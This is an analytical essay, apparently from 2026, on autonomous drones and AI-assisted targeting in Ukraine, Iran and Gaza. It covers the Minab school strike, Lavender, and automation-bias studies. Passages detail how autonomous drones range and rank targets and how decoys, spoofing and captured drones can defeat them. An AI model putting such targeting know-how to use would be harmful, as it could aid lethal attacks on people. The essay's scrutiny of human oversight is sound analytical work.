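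Russia also targets drone operators. The Cipher Brief reports that since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit, Rubicon, has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front, and that one brigade said it lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026, wants machines to do the fighting wherever possible to keep soldiers alive, a motive that would remain even without jamming.

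Good planning can sometimes beat jamming without autonomy. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned machines. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders, while drones watched and bombed from above. Pilots in separate places followed shared video feeds and timed their moves manually, and the machines did not communicate with each other. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Russian jamming did not disable any of the machines, and that Ukrainian infantry then seized ground it still held in March 2026. But a brigade can prepare one assault far more carefully than thousands of daily flights.

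### What moves onto the drone

Guidance in the last stretch of the flight was the first task to pass from operators to software. The operator picks a target on the video, and the software steers the drone to it. According to Army Recognition, the drone software company Auterion sells a small computer that does this. A simple tracker stores the patch of image that the operator marked, looks for the most similar patch in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. It doesn't need to recognise what the target is, but it can start following something else if smoke or a second vehicle crosses the picture.

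By January 2026 both armies had drones that sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack alone (Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026)). This changes human control less than it might seem, because a person saw the specific target shortly before impact. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last kilometre in 50 seconds, but nobody can call it back during that time. In the timing condition, a cut link makes the time to transmit infinite.

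Target recognition is a bigger step because the operator chooses only a kind of vehicle, not a specific one, and software trained on labelled pictures picks out vehicles of that kind. Some weapons have done a version of this for decades. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself, but radars are easier to recognise than trucks because they emit a distinctive signal.

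Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones in the air without a person approving each attack. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. That is plausible because there are few bystanders in the sky, but friendly aircraft could still be hit, as happened when Patriot crews shot some down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

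The evidence for autonomous attacks on people on the ground is weaker. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone-company owner and senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. He described a trial two years earlier in which drones in "Terminator Mode" flew to the front and killed Russian soldiers. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that the crew had no connection or video after launch and that "Everything it sees will be killed." His company has not repeated the trial.

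Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. That caution is reasonable because a crew without video cannot know whom its drone killed unless another drone is watching. If the account is accurate, the boundary of the area was the only limit on the killing, so a medic or a soldier trying to surrender inside it would also have been a target.

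Fedorov has since described a Ukrainian drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot. He says in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) that Ukraine has tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but has not mass-produced it.

### Swarm software in combat

Coordination between drones is the last job to move to software. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, many under jamming. One operator can supervise several drones, but still confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage.

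The large number of missions is good evidence that the software is in regular use at the front, but hardly any evidence that it helps groups of drones fight better. Over thirty months, the total averages about 3,300 missions a month, compared with some 200,000 drone launches. A "supported" mission could be a single drone navigating without satellites. Fink and Westlake don't give the size of the groups, the share of missions that hit their targets, or a comparison with drones flown individually by people.

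Public demonstrations suggest that drones are coordinated in small groups. In a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets. Auterion (2026), which ran the test, called it the first such test a company had run with small, expendable drones. The OFFSET swarm was far larger but carried no live warheads.

The operator's approval also depends on the link. If jamming cuts the link before the operator has confirmed the target, the drones must either give up the attack or act on permission given in advance. Armies that want to keep attacking under jamming will be drawn to giving permission in advance.

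### Autonomy from launch

Petraeus and Flanagan call this second option "autonomy from launch". The machines carry out the mission from the start without waiting for approval, adapt to what they meet, coordinate with each other and choose among actions that the commander has authorised. People watch and can change or abort the task while communications last. So far, this kind of autonomy exists only in an early form.

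Under this system, the commander does most of the work before take-off. The commander sets the area, the time limit, the permitted targets, the prohibited actions, the conditions for aborting, and what the drones should do if they lose contact or encounter something unexpected. Petraeus and Flanagan give the example of a commander who lets drones strike armoured vehicles moving along a certain corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school.

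They argue that jamming makes continuous control impossible and that machines react faster than people, so the side that waits for human approval will lose. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. People controlled every machine throughout the assault near Kharkiv, their main example of success. However, that assault took place two years ago, and if an army's drones stop attacking whenever the link fails, its enemy has a strong reason to buy jammers.

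The hospital rule, which requires a person to confirm any strike near the hospital, shows how hard it is to write limits for a drone that nobody can reach. When the link is down, nobody can confirm a strike, so the rule works as a ban if programmers have made the drone refuse by default. If they have programmed it to treat silence as consent, the rule offers no protection.

### The drone that chose its target in Sweden

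In September 2026 several outlets reported that a drone in Sweden had picked its own target and bombed it. The test took place in January, during a demonstration at Karlskoga by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. The software came from Scaleout, a Swedish company with NATO backing.

The drone flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). People had defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not step in. The drone relied on a map that a person had drawn, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

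Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the software works. A small vision model examines about 30 frames a second and needs some 30 milliseconds for each, during which a drone at 20 metres per second moves 60 centimetres. The software then estimates how far away the object is from how large it looks:

distance = focal length × real size ÷ size in the image

For example, if a missile launcher is 12 metres long, the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the launcher appears 24 pixels long, it is 500 metres away. Single-frame estimates were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent. The software averages many of these estimates, giving more weight to higher-confidence detections. Scaleout reports that the result came within one or two metres of the target's true position.

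A weighted formula then ranks the detected objects, and the highest-scoring one becomes the target. The ranking can change mid-flight without anyone's approval. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches there until it detects the target again with enough confidence. Scaleout doesn't explain how the drone tells the original vehicle from another of the same type that arrived later.

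The test shows that a cheap onboard computer can carry out the whole sequence. It shows less about jamming, because the link stayed open throughout. The drone didn't use the link to find or attack its target, but the pilot could have used it to intervene, which jamming would prevent. A single hit is also not enough to estimate an error rate.

The accounts don't quite match either. Scaleout names a different aircraft from the press reports and lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as targets, but no engineering vehicle. Perhaps the engineering vehicle stood in for one of these, or the accounts describe different flights.

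Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the screen showed the vehicle type and a probability of 89 per cent, and the weapon then released automatically. Even if that number were accurate, about one in nine identifications would be wrong. A model's confidence is also a poor guide when the scene differs from its training pictures, and Scaleout itself warns that camouflage, Arctic conditions and new target types make recognition worse. Someone had to decide before the flight that a score like 89 was high enough to attack. In an autonomous attack, that threshold matters as much as an order to fire, though it may look like a technical detail.

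### What changes after launch

The brigade at the river could set such limits on its explosive drones for the attack on the supply column. Each limit could work perfectly and still fail to cover something that a person would act on.

| Limit | Setting before launch | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Two kilometres of road, ending 500 metres before the village | Villagers flee along the road |
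| Time | 23:00 to 23:30 | A local ceasefire begins at 23:10 |
| Target type | Military trucks | The trucks are now carrying prisoners |
| Abort rule | Turn back if the camera and satellite navigation disagree | The commander decides to capture the ammunition |

Better recognition software might help with the villagers, if it could spot them and had a rule about them, but it would not help with the ceasefire, which changes nothing in the camera's picture.

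How often this matters depends heavily on time. Suppose that civilians enter a strike area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one group has arrived by the end of a flight is then:

chance = 1 − e^(−hours since launch ÷ 10)

The chance that civilians have entered the area is 1 per cent after six minutes and 18 per cent after two hours. A short time limit on a small, recently checked area therefore removes most of the risk from a single flight, but over a campaign of 500 six-minute flights, civilians would still arrive about five times. A drone that circles for hours waiting for a target needs much better recognition than one that flies straight to a position its operator saw a few minutes ago, yet long waits over enemy territory are part of the appeal of autonomous drones.

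Fink and Westlake warn that once links begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct weak intelligence, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences. Scaleout's software could follow all its rules and still attack the wrong convoy if the person who drew the map before launch relied on a day-old report. Fink and Westlake want NATO to define how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before it can support an autonomous mission.

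### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian experts believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it selected its final target itself. Its software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation.

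The evidence for autonomy is good, though indirect. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, that none was transmitting, and that investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside. Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed its Jetson Orin module, which costs a few hundred dollars. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wreckage in the published photographs is from other drones in the series. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

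The limits seem to have held, since the drone went to the place its operators had chosen and looked for the kind of object they had specified. But a person decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a geographic boundary can't protect civilians if a commander draws it around them. The software failed to steer the drone correctly, but a drone that worked properly might have blown up the propane and killed more people. Without a link, the operators had no chance to see people at the station and turn the drone away, if they had wanted to.

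The drone flew in a group of about six. Since none of them was transmitting, they probably followed similar instructions separately and could not coordinate as a swarm. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones over the city since May. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module can also help with navigation, so finding one doesn't prove that a weapon picks its own targets.

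### Decoys, spoofing and captured drones

An enemy can adapt to limits and software that don't change during a flight. Petraeus and Flanagan report that China's army has published doctrine on attacking an opponent's AI by corrupting its data and disrupting its algorithms. Simpler methods may be enough: US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding under cardboard boxes.

Suppose the enemy puts four convincing dummies next to one real missile launcher, and each drone picks a target at random. If the drones can tell each other what they have destroyed, they will need three attacks on average to hit the launcher. If jamming stops them from sharing this, and wrecks still look like targets, the average rises to five. Decoys and jamming thus work better together. But the Cipher Brief puts the price of the cheapest attack drones at $400, so even five of them with onboard computers would cost far less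 than a launcher. Decoys are therefore a better defence against expensive missiles than against cheap drones.

Dummy launchers do more damage when drones share their detections. Scaleout's drones record each detection and send it to other drones and to the ground team whenever they have a link. If one drone's software misidentifies a dummy as a real launcher, a launcher can appear on everyone's map, possibly in the wrong place. If the dummy is half the size of a real launcher, the software will calculate that it is 500 metres away when it is 250. The drone would still reach the dummy by steering towards it in the camera image, but a battery that fired at the recorded position could hit whatever stands 250 metres behind the dummy.

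Spoofing can make a drone misplace the boundary of its strike area. In the table, the strike area ends 500 metres before the village. If false signals shift the drone's calculated position 800 metres away from the village, the software will treat the first 300 metres of the village as part of the strike area. The drone would then attack people its limits were meant to protect, even though it was following those limits exactly. Averaging many measurements doesn't help, because the error is the same in all of them. A better defence is to compare the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, which is apparently how the Russian drones kept to their course. Snow, smoke or new ruins can make the pictures hard to match.

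An enemy can also learn more from capturing a drone that works without a link, because the drone has to carry its instructions, while most of a remote-controlled drone's instructions stay with its operator. Some of the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and the module that Ukrainian experts examined was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images for the route and the code listing the kinds of target. With that knowledge, a defender could cover the propane tanks, set up false ones in an empty field or place anti-aircraft guns along the route. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that Ukraine did any of this.

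Encryption would make such reading harder, but an enemy could still learn the rules by watching. If armoured vehicles near a school keep surviving, their commanders will work out that a rule protects the vehicles and will park more of them beside schools. The attacker must then give up those targets or loosen the rule, and either way the children are in more danger than before.

Frequent software updates can leave an enemy little time to exploit what it learns from a captured drone. Scaleout wants battalions to retrain their models on what they meet in the field and share the improvements, so that every battalion's model soon recognises new camouflage that one of them has found. But if a battalion labels dummies as real launchers, the shared model will learn that mistake too. Ukraine already updates its drone software every two weeks, according to Petraeus and Flanagan. Updates that frequent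 also leave operators little time to find out how the current version behaves.

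## Approving targets at high volume in Iran and Gaza

People approved the targets in the American campaign against Iran and the Israeli campaign in Gaza, but software helped supply so many that their approval may have meant little. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the US Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They also hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing 156 people.

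### How Maven works

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, now covers most of the steps from finding a target to striking it.

It starts by merging data. By 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that these include radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications. On the operator's map, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike.

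Possible targets then go to a screen called the Target Workbench, where an operator approves or rejects them and puts them in order. Stanley described choosing a target as "Left click, right click, left click." Maven recommends which unit should attack each target, with what munition and from what direction, taking into account flying time and the weapons each aircraft carries. Once the operator decides, Maven can send the order directly to a weapon system.

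Maven is therefore a decision-support system with a human in the loop. A Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. But an operator can approve a target with the same click whether they have studied it for an hour or not at all.

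For fixed sites, most of the checking is supposed to happen earlier. Under the usual procedure described in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it closely. People look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. So several people may see a site without any of them examining it from scratch.

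Maven can also misidentify objects in images. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, repeated by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has probably improved since then. The figures are also of little relevance to fixed sites, whose coordinates usually come from a database.

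### A thousand targets in a day

Maven could reportedly process fewer than 100 targets a day before it had image recognition, about 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once language models were added. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, an average of about 340 a day. Roughly three times that many were struck on the first day.

Reports differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed. (Anthropic and the Pentagon were by then in a dispute over how the military could use it.) The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and NOTUS writes that it reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* states that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti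 describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

These could all describe the same work. If an officer asked for the most important naval sites in a province and Claude answered from intelligence files, one person might call the answer a summary and another a list of suggested targets. Many of the sites were probably already on Central Command's list, so Claude is unlikely to have discovered 1,000 new ones. Without records of the officers' questions and Claude's answers, outsiders can't tell how much it influenced the choice of targets.

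The speed of the strikes did not win the war quickly. In July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Maven helped choose the next target, but someone still had to judge whether striking it would help end the war.

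### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys and girls on separate floors, though many reports call it a girls' school. Its building had once been part of an adjacent compound of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. By October 2016 a wall separated it from the compound, and the school had its own entrances. Satellite images from the next two years show a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

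An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to an American report on the Pentagon's investigation relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency's database continued to list the building as part of the compound. The New York Times notes that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which may be why nobody corrected the entry. Yet the school was easy to find in public sources, including a listing of Iranian businesses.

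The reviewers' workload grew just before the war. Hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Officials told Bloomberg that President Trump's demand for an overwhelming first attack had also left less time to compile targets.

In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who said databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school.

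The 28th was a Saturday, a working day in Iran. At about 11 a.m., after news of attacks on Tehran, the staff decided to close the school and began calling parents. The first missiles struck the area at about 11:22, before many parents could get there. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count of the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Earlier reports gave higher totals, such as the 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

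Some witnesses recall that the principal had moved surviving children to a prayer room when the second missile hit. Accounts differ on how much time passed between the two missiles. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, argues that American forces had a chance to reconsider between the first media reports and their later strikes on the area. Iranian outlets began reporting the attack at 1:47 p.m., and according to one chronology, a second round of strikes came at about 2:30. If that is right, someone could have noticed the mistake in the roughly forty minutes between.

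### The missing official account

Trump at first blamed Iran, although Iran has no Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) reported the cause was probably an intelligence error. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted a report in April, and in May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

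By 26 November the Pentagon had still not published it. Crust News, a small and openly partisan outlet, cites Bloomberg as reporting that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had held it back until after the midterm elections. In July, AP (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Trump has since conceded that "mistakes are made" and that "nobody did that on purpose", but has doubted that any report could be conclusive.

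The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency would review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced this stage, and that it had taken so long because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources call this damage control. They also say that Central Command shared what investigators had learned with only a handful of officers. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from the interviews.

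In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

### What part AI played

People made the original mistake. They classified the building as military, failed to correct the entry after the school moved in, and recorded the correction in a system that few others used. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources also blamed people.

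The account changed somewhat in September, when Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and out-of-date images. According to CCTV's version, some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

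In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target, though Maven may only have relayed a site that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already listed. Petraeus is probably right that a person made the final decision, since that was the official procedure, but he was stating his belief, not the investigators' findings.

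The accounts are consistent if an old entry reached Maven, Maven presented it alongside a thousand others, and some of the staff assumed that the software had checked it. In that case, AI didn't generate the target, but it didn't detect the mistake either. Automation bias can't fully explain what happened, though, because commanders also bypassed correct warnings.

No public source establishes whether Maven displayed those warnings to the person who approved the target, whether Claude summarised the file on Minab, whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images, or how long anyone spent reviewing the site.

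### Lavender

Similar questions arose two years earlier about Israel's Lavender system, which picks out people rather than places. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *'Lavender'*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system analysed surveillance data on Gaza's residents and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

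Intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred marked people manually and found that about 10 per cent had been marked by mistake. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil servant or a man with the same name as a fighter.

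One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 15 minutes per name, the same list would take 9,250 hours. If 10 per cent of the names were marked wrongly and the check caught none of these errors, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

The number of targets also depends on the minimum score for putting someone on the list. Suppose 5,000 people score above 90, of whom 5 per cent are not fighters, and another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, of whom 20 per cent are not fighters. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 triples the list and raises the number of wrong names from 250 to 2,250. A commander can therefore get more targets without changing the software, and an error rate measured at one threshold won't hold at another.

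The Israeli military denies much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition, and it says commanders weigh the expected civilian harm before every strike. The military called the +972 figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion.

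The dispute may be partly about words. If a database ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, an officer can use it as a target list, whatever it is officially called. A directive that requires an independent examination doesn't prove that exhausted officers carried one out in the first weeks of a war. But the six anonymous officers may not have seen how every unit worked. Time-stamped approval logs could settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published any.

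Later reporting supports some of the related claims. In December 2024 The New York Times found that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which is close to what Abraham's sources had said. In April 2025 it reported that Israel had used an AI tool for analysing telephone calls to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strikes that killed Biari also killed more than 125 civilians. The software seems to have helped find the right man, and the civilians died because people had decided how many others could be killed with him. Neither report establishes Lavender's error rate or how long officers spent on each name.

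The Cove argues that any army using AI to recommend targets at scale needs a clear procedure for approving them, and that it hardly matters whether officers had 20 seconds or 200 to review each target, or whether the error rate was 1 or 10 per cent. Armies do need such a procedure, but the error rate also matters, because raising it from 1 to 10 per cent would raise the number of people wrongly identified as targets from 370 to 3,700.

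### Experiments on automation bias

Peter Layton, an Australian defence scholar cited in The Cove, thinks the reported 20-second approvals came from automation bias and a related bias towards action. Lack of time could also explain them. Experiments can distinguish bias from lack of time better than wartime reports can, but few experiments use soldiers.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's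 confidence in themselves and the way the researchers described the AI also affected how much people relied on it.

This suggests that a short introductory course could turn soldiers' distrust into overconfidence. The study can't establish that, because it measured what people already knew and did not assign anyone to a course. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake.

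Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw briefly displayed images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then chose whether to fire. A robot commented on their decisions. The images were hard to make out, so it was reasonable to want a second opinion, but the robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

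A trial from 2025 comes closer to the question of training, though its subjects were doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

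Training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but it may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group to rule that out. It also had no group that worked without advice, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. A better test for armed forces would randomly assign targeting officers to different kinds of training, plant errors in some of the targets, and measure how many errors each group caught under realistic time pressure.

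### Minutes per target

The time available for each target follows from three numbers:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × hours × 60 ÷ targets

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets for the Iran campaign. If ten reviewers were on duty at all times, they could spend 14.4 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, just under three minutes at 5,000 a day, and 36 seconds at 1,000 an hour, which one report described as a possible future pace. That time would include opening the file, looking at the images and asking a colleague. Reviewers would have less time per target if two people had to check each one, or if most of the targets arrived at once.

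The number of mistakes that reach the weapons depends on two more figures:

wrong targets approved = targets × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 2 per cent of 13,000 proposed targets were wrong, reviewers would see 260 wrong targets. They would approve 26 of these if they rejected 90 per cent of them, and 130 if they rejected only half.

Volume affects both parts of the calculation, because hurried reviewers catch less. Suppose that the catch rate is 1 − e^(−minutes ÷ 5), so that a reviewer with five minutes catches 63 per cent of mistakes. With ten reviewers and an error rate of 2 per cent, the results are:

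| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Wrong targets proposed | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 20 | 94% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 44% | 56 |
| 24,000 | 0.6 | 480 | 11% | 426 |

Five times as many targets produce about fifty times as many wrong approvals. The exact figures depend on an invented curve, but the pattern will hold whenever reviewers need minutes to find a mistake. In the bottom row, people are still formally in the loop because they approve every strike, but they barely check the targets.

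An army can respond by adding reviewers. Keeping 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day would take 50 people on duty at all times, or at least 150 in three shifts. The army could also spend less time on isolated tanks and more on buildings in towns. This is sensible if targets are sorted reliably, but the database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so the school could have been placed among the targets that get a quick review.

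More time doesn't help reviewers catch every mistake either. Albergotti points out that reviewers who had only the old information about Minab would have had little reason to doubt it. If five of the 20 wrong targets in the top row came from database entries the reviewers also relied on, they would approve those five no matter how long they studied the file. To catch the errors, they would need a source that the original mistake had not affected, such as a new satellite image or the analyst's note from 2019.

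The same applies to a second reviewer, which The Cove proposes for the riskiest strikes. Two people looking at the same screen may agree for the same bad reason, as may have happened with the Patriot batteries.

### Could these systems reduce civilian harm?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake in Minab, because it can process far more information than human analysts and could have found the school by comparing images or searching the web. He compares the debate to the one about self-driving cars, whose rare crashes get more attention than the larger number caused by human drivers. The argument has some force, because software doesn't get tired and is good at comparing two images of the same place. But the military already had software that could compare images, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it on the school.

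Human targeting does not set a very high standard for AI to meet. The New York Times obtained the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014. The assessments describe flawed intelligence and rushed targeting, and in one case the military mistook a child for an object. A fair test of AI targeting would compare it with this record rather than with perfection.

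Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing military tasks can repeat these mistakes faster. Lewis adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them. One simple feature could be for the software to refuse to send any site to the Target Workbench until someone had checked it against a recent image. A warning wouldn't be enough, because commanders bypassed the warnings they had.

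People also have to act on a feature like this. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such accidents. According to Bloomberg, cuts to the staff who protect civilians were among the causes of the strike.

Even if AI makes each strike safer, it can increase the total harm by making more strikes possible. If people choose 1,000 targets and 2 per cent are wrong, there are 20 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of targets, there are 30. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the extra strikes achieve. They might be justified if they ended the war sooner, but so far there is no sign of that in the Iran campaign.

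To test the claim, investigators would need a record of every proposed target, including those that people rejected, because they can't calculate the catch rate from approved targets alone. The record should give the source and age of the information, the software version, any warnings, what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and who approved the strike. The Cove proposes that units keep some of this, including the model's name, its confidence and the evidence people used to verify its recommendation.

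Planting errors in an exercise run at wartime pace would measure more directly how often reviewers catch them. The organisers could mix 50 false targets, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, into a realistic list. If reviewers rejected 35 of them, they would have caught 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

Investigators must also find out what each strike hit, and they should not rely on the data used to recommend it. They could then compare strikes proposed by AI with strikes proposed by people on similar targets, since a moving launcher is harder to identify than a fixed radar. To reliably tell a 2 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent one, they would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind. The Iran campaign was large enough for such a study, but as of early July the Pentagon had not ordered a full intelligence review even of the strike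 on the school.

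## War games between automated forces

Software that proposes a thousand targets a day is dangerous even when only one side has it. When both sides automate, each system also reacts to the other, and they can widen a fight faster than either government can follow. Nobody has yet fought a war in which both armies left such decisions to software, so the evidence comes from a stock-market crash, a war game with human players, and simulations in which language models play national leaders.

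NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody intended, such as a drone that strays and hits a ship. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts on purpose but doesn't realise how the other will take it, as when it sends out a patrol that the other mistakes for the start of an attack.

### How two working systems can escalate

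Suppose automated mortars face each other across the brigade's river. Both commanders want restraint, so each has set the software to return exactly as many rounds as it receives. But each side's radar overcounts incoming rounds by 20 per cent. One side fires ten rounds, the other counts twelve and fires twelve, and the first then counts about fourteen. If each reply takes 20 seconds, the twelfth comes after four minutes and consists of 89 rounds. Headquarters may not have worked out by then who fired first.

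Both systems are following their orders, and a 20 per cent error might look harmless in a test of either one. Whether the shooting grows depends on both sides:

growth per exchange = side A's reply ratio × side B's reply ratio

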